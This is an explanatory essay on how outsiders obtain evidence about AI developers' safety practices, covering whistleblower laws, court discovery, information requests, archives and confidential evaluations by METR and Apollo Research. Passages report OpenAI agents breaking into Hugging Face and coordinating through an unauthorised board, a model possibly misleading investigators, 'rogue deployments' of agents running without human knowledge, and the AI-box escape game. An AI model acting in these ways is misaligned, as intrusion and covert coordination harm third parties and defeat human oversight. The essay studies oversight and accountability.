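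The open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tried to remove some of these barriers. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public if those channels failed.

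OpenAI said it welcomed debate and pointed to a hotline for anonymous concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the letter to a Rorschach test, in which readers would see whatever they already thought about the AI safety movement. The letter contains almost no details, so this is a fair criticism of its value as evidence, but it is less fair to the signatories, who were asking for permission to give those details.

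### Which disclosures the law protects

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, since they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct and much of what worried the signatories was legal. California lawmakers have since responded, and the European Union has extended its existing whistleblower rules to AI. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (the American bill in the table) in May 2025.

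| Law | Whom it covers | Subject of the disclosure | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the job of investigating or fixing the problem |
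| EU Whistleblower Directive, for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer and public authorities, including the EU's AI Office, and the public under certain conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security vulnerabilities, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and the employer |

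SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against these employees or using a contract to silence them. The largest developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously within the company and must update the person who reported each month on their response. The law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, generally a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

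An employee with a concern like the one about GPT-4o would therefore struggle to show a catastrophic danger, since even the critics expected the model to pass. The employee would do better to report a violation of the developer's safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. A tester who reasonably believed that a rushed test broke the framework could report this to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not protect the tester for telling the Washington Post.

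SB 53 is more likely to cover the employees who emailed about monitoring, because they wrote to executives, but that would depend on their duties and on how serious a danger they reasonably saw. The law doesn't protect an employee who gives information without permission to an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the developer. METR may nonetheless understand the information far better than an official would.

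The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 that lets people send information anonymously and receive follow-up questions. The EU's whistleblower directive protects public disclosure more broadly than the American laws do. It can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation. But countries enforce it through their own employment law, and an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American company would probably find it hard to use the directive to challenge a dismissal there.

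SB 53 protects employees but not contractors, who do much of companies' red teaming. The federal bill would cover both. It would also stop employers from making staff sign away its protections or take disputes over them to private arbitration. Like SB 53, the bill is designed to get information to officials, so researchers would still have to wait for officials to publish it.

### Those who leave and those who stay

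People who speak publicly about a company's safety failures are disproportionately those who have left it or disagreed with its leaders. Some left in order to speak. Miles Brundage, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, cited limits on what he could publish as one reason. Others have new jobs in which criticizing their old employer is useful. Kokotajlo, who has criticized OpenAI for years, now runs a research nonprofit on the future of AI.

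Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term AI safety had left by August 2024. With that many departures, the views of those who left are a large part of what the team thought, not the views of a fringe. However, the figure is an estimate from Kokotajlo, who had himself left, and people also leave for better pay or to follow a friend.

Current employees have reasons to defend the company. They own shares in it, work with the people being criticized, and may have run the tests in question. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a sale of employees' shares was pending, and most of the staff backed his return. Many no doubt thought he was the better leader, but they also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Current employees can still look things up, though, which gives them an advantage over people who have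 left.

All insiders have motives, so it is more useful to ask how a person knew and whether the statement helps or hurts their own side. The preparedness team's representative was defending his own work when he spoke to the Post, so his description of the tests as sufficient is weak evidence that they were. His admission that the schedule was squeezed is much stronger evidence, because he had good reason to deny it.

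## What do court files, information requests and archives add?

Interviews and leaks depend on people who are willing to talk, but a court can order a company to hand over documents it would rather withhold. Freedom-of-information laws can similarly require government offices to release some records. These documents usually predate the dispute, so they show what staff wrote before they knew the outcome.

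### What lawsuits bring out

In the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. Lawyers send written requests, judges decide which requests go too far, and witnesses answer questions under oath in depositions. The public sees little of this. Courts commonly let a company mark its papers as confidential, and outsiders can read one only if a lawyer files it with the court or shows it to a jury and the judge doesn't seal it. Most lawsuits end before trial, and most of the documents stay with the lawyers.

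Discovery is also limited to what the lawsuit is about. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social media platforms, and later asked for records about the company's AI chatbots. Meta objected that chatbots were outside the case and that it couldn't produce the records in the two months left for gathering evidence. Attorney General Raúl Torrez won that argument at a November 2025 hearing, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports. If he had lost, the public might not have seen what Meta's safety staff wrote about the chatbots.

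The state filed some of their emails and messages in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that in one from January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were minors, and that the company's global head of safety agreed with him. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. With these messages, researchers can establish who objected and when without relying on anyone's memory.

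The documents cited in the filing are weaker evidence about Zuckerberg himself. He wrote none of them, and his staff's accounts of his views conflict. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, but according to a meeting summary, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". Meta's spokesman accused the state of "cherry-picking documents", which is a reasonable warning about any court filing, since lawyers choose documents that help their client. But Meta has all of its own documents and can file the ones that give a different picture, which is more than a company can usually do about an anonymous leak.

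Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) appeared in February, during the trial. Outsiders rarely learn how an unreleased product did in testing. The result doesn't show that Meta was careless, since a company that holds back a product because tests found it unsafe is using those tests as intended.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026), the jury found in March that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and the penalty was $375 million. The verdict is mostly about social media, so it doesn't show how dangerous the chatbots were.

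Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced less information about testing, even though it went to a three-week trial in spring 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes the central fight as one over whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

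The evidence in court included the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders' emails and text messages, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Historians of OpenAI will find these valuable, but they mainly document how the founders fell out. Safety reviews came up in testimony from witnesses such as Rosie Campbell, who discussed the GPT-4 trial in India. The judge's dismissal of Musk's claims doesn't affect the authenticity of the exhibits. Researchers looking for test results would do better with lawsuits about harm from a particular product, because in those cases the tests are relevant to the claim.

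### Leaked memos about OpenAI's leaders

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI based on hundreds of pages of previously undisclosed documents. According to Tech Brew, the documents included memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work there before co-founding Anthropic. One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of behaviour he attributed to Sam Altman, and the first item is "Lying". Amodei came to a similar view in his notes.

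A court file helps show where the memos came from. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for OpenAI's independent directors. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked some of her claims with the other people involved. So we can be confident that Sutskever wrote the memo, but less confident that everything in it is right. OpenAI later hired a law firm to investigate and announced that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The investigation produced no written report, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the memos.

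The memos help readers judge how far to trust safety assurances from OpenAI's leaders. A reader who finds Sutskever convincing will give less weight to a statement that the company tested a model thoroughly, but still won't know what the model did in the tests.

The New Yorker's most checkable claim is about how much computing power OpenAI gave its Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. The magazine reported that the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is far below the pace the promise implied, though not strictly incompatible with it, because OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. When five senators asked in July 2024 whether the company would keep its promise, Altman replied in a public post that it would give at least 20% of its computing power to safety work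 across the whole company, which is a different promise because it counts other teams' work. Legislators' letters often get this kind of result. The senators couldn't compel an answer and Altman chose the wording, but the public can now compare his statement with the original promise.

Leakers choose which pages to pass on, and journalists then choose which lines to print. Readers of The New Yorker can't tell whether other pages of Amodei's notes praised Altman. Selection matters less when a leaked document is a company's official policy, because the wording itself is newsworthy. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's guidelines for chatbots allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta called this permission an error and said it was changing its policies, which confirmed that the document was real.

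### Asking the government

Freedom-of-information laws cover government offices, so a request can obtain a company's test results only if a government office holds a copy. Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency normally has 20 working days to respond and can withhold information under nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 information that another law protects, Exemption 4 confidential business information, and Exemption 5 internal deliberation and legal advice. The agency must release whatever it can separate from the exempt parts. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to supply a "Vaughn index", which describes each document it withheld and explains why.

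Agencies can release most of the pages they review and still withhold the important part. In October 2026 the FBI answered a request about election security from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to Cato's *The FBI Built Secret AI “Election” Investigation Rules*, the FBI reviewed 41 pages and released 34, none of which answered any of the six questions asked. The released pages did show that the FBI had been writing guidance on when agents may investigate AI-generated political content. But the FBI blacked out the sentence listing what would trigger an investigation, citing an exemption for law-enforcement techniques.

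The White House's framework for testing AI models is a harder case. An executive order of June 2026 called for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most advanced models before release. Officials finished the framework by the start of August but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an Axios report in which one official told reporters that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

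Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework from four government bodies on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. It sought the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement, and the nonprofit narrowed its request to four categories of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused to produce the key documents on 30 October. The government had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

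The index of the withheld records is still informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises it. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page file dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the document on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release. The earliest message predates the framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the rules.

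The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which applies only to classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, someone may have classified the document afterwards, or the exemption may not apply. A court could decide whether it applies, but Bot Mutiny found no such ruling. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, had argued that executive privilege doesn't cover the agencies involved, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The government nonetheless cited presidential communications as one ground for withholding the framework.

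Anonymous sources revealed more about the framework's contents than the lawsuit did. The day after the official's remark, several people briefed on White House meetings described its scope to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it leaves out open models. Outsiders can't check that description without the text. The index is good evidence that the document exists but gives almost no information about its contents.

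Even if Protect Democracy wins, the public won't learn how any model performed. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that the order leaves no way to obtain the benchmarking criteria or the results through information requests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models. Its American counterpart has already stopped publishing its assessments.

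Congress can go further than an information request because its committees, which the majority party controls, can issue legally binding subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and that Senator Ed Markey joked that Congress would have to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. A committee chooses which of the papers it receives to publish, as a lawyer chooses exhibits.

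### Deleted pages and old mailing lists

In early May 2026 NIST announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models with the government for testing. *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by Gold and Holmes, reports that the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website by 21 May. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed the executive order, according to sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

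Researchers can often recover such pages from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of websites. If it saved an announcement on 8 May and an error message at the same address on 19 May, a researcher could read the original text and would know that somebody removed it between those dates. The saved copies wouldn't show who ordered the removal or why, which in this case journalists had to learn from their sources. They also wouldn't show that the companies had withdrawn from the agreements. The archive doesn't save every page and may miss one that is online for only a few hours, so it is sensible to save a copy of anything important on first reading it.

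Forums and mailing lists preserve material that nobody prepared for publication, such as the complaint on Microsoft's support forum that later helped reveal the Bing trial in India. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, played an AI in text conversations and tried to persuade the person playing its guard to release it. The players agreed not to publish the conversations, but the archive of SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, contains the rules and the announcements that the first two guards had let him out.

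In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had since played three more games, for money, and lost two. Someone who read only the posts from 2002 would think he always won. The archive is good evidence of the rules and the results. But because the players kept the conversations private, it can't show how he won or whether the same arguments would work for an AI system.

### Archives big enough to count

A few documents can show that something happened, but a large archive can also show whether it was typical. The best-known example comes from the tobacco industry. In 1994 someone sent about 4,000 pages of internal papers from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The papers showed that a company lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963, three decades before tobacco executives told Congress it was not. But the company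 could still say that a hostile source had picked the pages.

That defence became much harder to make in 1998. Minnesota had taken the cigarette companies to trial and obtained tens of millions of pages in discovery. In their settlement with the state, the companies agreed to keep these in a public depository. Later that year, a settlement with 46 other states required them to post litigation documents on public websites at their own expense. The university copied the documents from these websites into a searchable archive, which now holds more than 14 million documents.

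The tobacco companies' documents became public because the settlement terms required it, whereas many settlements keep documents secret. A state that sues an AI developer could similarly demand that the company publish its evaluations, but a family that needs money for a child's care may have to accept secrecy in return for it. The tobacco archive contains only what the companies had to produce, and they withheld many papers as confidential communications with their lawyers. Courts in Minnesota forced the companies to release about 39,000 of these papers after finding evidence that the companies had used their lawyers to hide fraud. An AI company can also send a worrying evaluation to its lawyers, though that alone doesn't make the facts in it privileged.

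Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) showed how to compare private and public documents systematically. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications*, they coded 187 documents from 1977 to 2014 for whether each presented climate change as real and caused by humans, as serious, and as solvable. The documents were 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 New York Times advertisements that resembled opinion pieces.

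After allowing for doubt that was reasonable at the time, they found that 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed articles acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the advertisements did, and 81% expressed doubt. They concluded that the company had contributed to climate science while misleading the public about it.

ExxonMobil called the study inaccurate and pointed out that activists opposed to the company had helped to fund it. It also hired a specialist in content analysis, who argued that the coding was unreliable and the choice of documents biased. The company's most substantial objection was that Exxon and Mobil had been competitors until they merged in 1999. Many of the early advertisements were Mobil's, while most of the internal papers were Exxon's, so the study could have mistaken a disagreement between the two companies for hypocrisy.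 In 2020 Supran and Oreskes replied with a larger set of advertisements and separate results for Exxon, Mobil and the merged company, and found that each had misled the public.

The reply deals well with the merger but not with how the internal papers came to light. Journalists had published many of them because they were newsworthy, so 80% may be too high for the company's files as a whole. However, the main contrast doesn't depend on that figure, because the peer-reviewed articles gave almost the same result. Those articles were public, and the company itself had listed many of them.

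A similar study of an AI developer could compare its internal evaluations, papers, system cards and blog posts about the same model. Researchers can already compare the public documents, but including the internal evaluations would require a lawsuit or leak that released more than a handful of pages.

### What nobody kept

None of these methods can recover a document that no longer exists. Companies routinely delete old emails and messages, which is generally legal in the US until they have reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, a November 2026 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advised AI companies to review their document-retention rules before the new Congress began its inquiries. The advice may lead some companies to keep more, since destroying evidence can be worse for them than producing it.

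In 2023, the judge in a lawsuit over Google's app store found that the company had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which its system deleted after 24 hours by default. He told the jury that it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury could draw that conclusion because it knew the chats had existed, but an outsider who finds no record of a safety test usually can't tell whether the company deleted the record or never made one. A regulator or lawyer should therefore ask early for the company's retention schedule, which shows what kinds of records it kept and for how long.

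## What can outside evaluators report when they are given confidential access?

Documents released through lawsuits and information requests usually reach researchers long after the events. A company can instead let an outside evaluator see unreleased models or internal records while the work is under way. The evaluator signs a contract, studies the material, writes a private report for the company and publishes what the contract allows. Readers never see most of the evidence, so they need to know what the company could remove from the published version.

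In 2025 OpenAI reviewed two METR reports before they came out, one evaluating GPT-5 and the other reviewing OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had METR delete a reference to an early draft of a published paper, because it treats such drafts as confidential. METR (2025) reports that its conclusions didn't change. The deletion was minor, but a company that can approve a report can also withhold approval, and outsiders may then never learn that the report exists.

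### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents working inside leading developers could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies also told METR about incidents privately. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public facts about itself METR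 could disclose, METR wrote one public report on all four.

The companies had no right to approve the public text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. A company could therefore keep a fact out of the report but couldn't stop METR from stating a conclusion. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. An evaluator with only the released models would have struggled to reach any conclusion about this, because it depends on unreleased models and how each company uses them.

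METR says it noted a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the main claims, and these removals are not marked in the text. METR also set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions, because it depends on good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

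Each of these choices is reasonable on its own, since no evaluator should publish a claim it can't defend. But they all favour the companies, so the public report probably makes the companies look somewhat better than the private reports do. It also does little to show which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

### Leaving without notice

METR also let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved facts for publication. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw.

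Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this, and the evaluator finds serious problems at four of them. If two of those four withdraw before publication, the share of companies with serious problems falls from 40% (four of ten) to 25% (two of eight) in the public report, even though the evaluator describes every remaining company accurately. This is publication bias with companies missing instead of studies, and outsiders can't measure it without a list of who joined. The four companies in METR's report may be the only ones that took part, or a fifth may have left.

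The option to exit silently can also affect the companies that stay. If a company can leave without consequences, it can bargain over redactions, and the evaluator has a reason to agree because losing the company would damage the report more than omitting a detail. There is no public evidence that any company did this, but METR cites the silent exit as an example of how its need for good relations shaped the process.

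METR may not have been able to recruit four competitors without the option, and a report on four companies is better than none. The option also matters less if METR repeats the exercise, as it tentatively planned to do in late 2026. If one of the four were missing from the second report, readers would notice and could ask why. Publishing the list of participants at the start would let readers notice a departure the first time too, and a company could still keep its reasons for leaving private.

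### Investigating the breach at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine the records while its own investigation was under way. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains what OpenAI supplied at each stage.

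On their first visit, at the end of July, the investigators received about 80 transcripts of individual agents' actions, and later about 200 more. They also received messages from an unauthorised board that the agents had used to communicate. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first draft, the investigators told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the records were.

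On the second visit, in early August, the investigators tested this by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, this time selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. Some overlapped with the first set. The investigators repeated their test on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts and found the exact point where an agent had written the message in 93 of 100 cases.

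This test is worth copying because an evaluator usually has to trust the company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant. Here the investigators could use the nearly complete set of messages to estimate independently how many transcripts were missing. OpenAI also deserves credit for not stopping at the second visit. When METR asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI initially preferred to go ahead with the existing records and state their limits. The public report would then have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, a portion that OpenAI had selected.

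The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They had too much material to read in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the models involved in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

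OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model.

The public report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the evaluator says whether the company removed anything important that the text doesn't mention. METR said that OpenAI had not. Without such a statement, readers couldn't tell a nearly complete report from one that had lost its main evidence. But the statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and it covers only the questions METR was allowed to investigate.

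The seven questions covered matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they worked together. The agreed period began on 26 June, earlier than Fortune reported, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and whether the breach was part of a broader pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's report cannot be used to confirm or refute that claim, because the question of a broader pattern was outside its scope.

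OpenAI's own report covers some of what the outside evaluators had to leave out, such as the warning signs in May and early July. METR's report is more useful for judging the evidence because it explains how OpenAI selected the transcripts and marks many of the facts that METR took from OpenAI without checking.

The two reports are not independent. OpenAI wrote its account partly from METR's findings, and METR's evidence came from OpenAI. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two teams that had collected their own records. The end date of the attack on Hugging Face is better established, because Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July and the agents' transcripts are consistent with that.

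### Reviewing a company's own risk report

An evaluator can also check a company's report about itself. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. A reviewer with this access can judge whether the redactions leave readers with a fair impression. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar check for details too dangerous to publish. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

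METR's next review, in May 2026, was harsher. METR examined a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks from automated AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions.

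An outside evaluator can review confidential evidence without judging whether the company was right to leave it out of its public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

METR later made its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

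The list is helpful but can't replace the evidence. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Other experts, who won't see the redacted material, might have interpreted it differently.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, supported the idea in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses it internally. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an outsider can't learn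 by testing the model.

A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. If the developer publishes its claims first, this resembles pre-registration. Apollo stood to benefit from the proposal, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator itself.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model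 architecture.

These terms apply only to METR for now. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

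METR's November assessment doesn't seem to fit the new terms, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Perhaps METR did the work under an older agreement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise that ran from August to October, and if this is the same work, it began before the new terms were announced. A later report will show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower categories.

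OpenAI's programme is at an earlier stage. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, but Apollo did not say when the work would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal tests. OpenAI wrote only that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some findings.

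*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

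Journalists can report testimony more freely than evaluators can. The New York Times could report that three OpenAI employees remembered a Slack channel about sycophancy, but an Apollo evaluator who heard this from the same three people would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before reporting it. The evaluators may also be unable to look for the channel themselves. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack.

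Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An approved list could reassure the employees on it that they are allowed to talk. Other employees will probably be more cautious, particularly after OpenAI fired researchers who believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators.

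OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues, correctly on the announced terms, that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

### Can an evaluator who needs access be frank?

METR's published work shows how much it needs developers to give it access. Of the 15 evaluation reports it lists, it produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it gets free use of the models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. METR says it worried during that investigation about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry influenced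 its drafting and editing.

Commercial ties can add to the pressure. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

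Still, dependence on access hasn't prevented all criticism. METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave it much deeper access. METR's redaction statements also differ, which gives readers more reason to pay attention to them than if each offered the same reassurance. It reported in August that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note, and in November that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

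But these are fairly easy cases. Criticism of a company's reasoning harms it less than the disclosure of a serious failure unknown to outsiders, and the break-in at Hugging Face was already public when METR arrived. The harder test will come when an evaluator finds an unknown failure that the company wants to keep quiet.

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that published terms let readers allow for the evaluator's position. The table compares the terms.

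| Assessment | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information | The scope and terms, and whether anything important is missing without a note |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
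| METR inside Anthropic, October terms | Limited categories, such as customer data | The nature of the redactions, and whether METR thinks them justified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm information |

The reply is strongest when a company can redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data. Removing customer data from every report, whether reassuring or alarming, shouldn't make the company look safer. The reply is weaker when a company can remove any non-public information, because most evidence of an unknown failure is non-public. OpenAI's promise not to redact findings for being unfavourable only partly addresses this, because an unfavourable finding may also be confidential, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to the redaction.

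Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company has a serious problem, and that evaluators never report a problem that doesn't exist. If an evaluator with favorable contract terms would find and report a real problem 90% of the time, a reassuring report lowers the chance to about 4%. If restrictions and caution mean the evaluator would report a real problem only 50% of the time, the same report lowers it to about 18%. Readers who know the terms can tell that the second report deserves less trust, but they can't calculate how much less, because no contract specifies how often the evaluator would report a problem.

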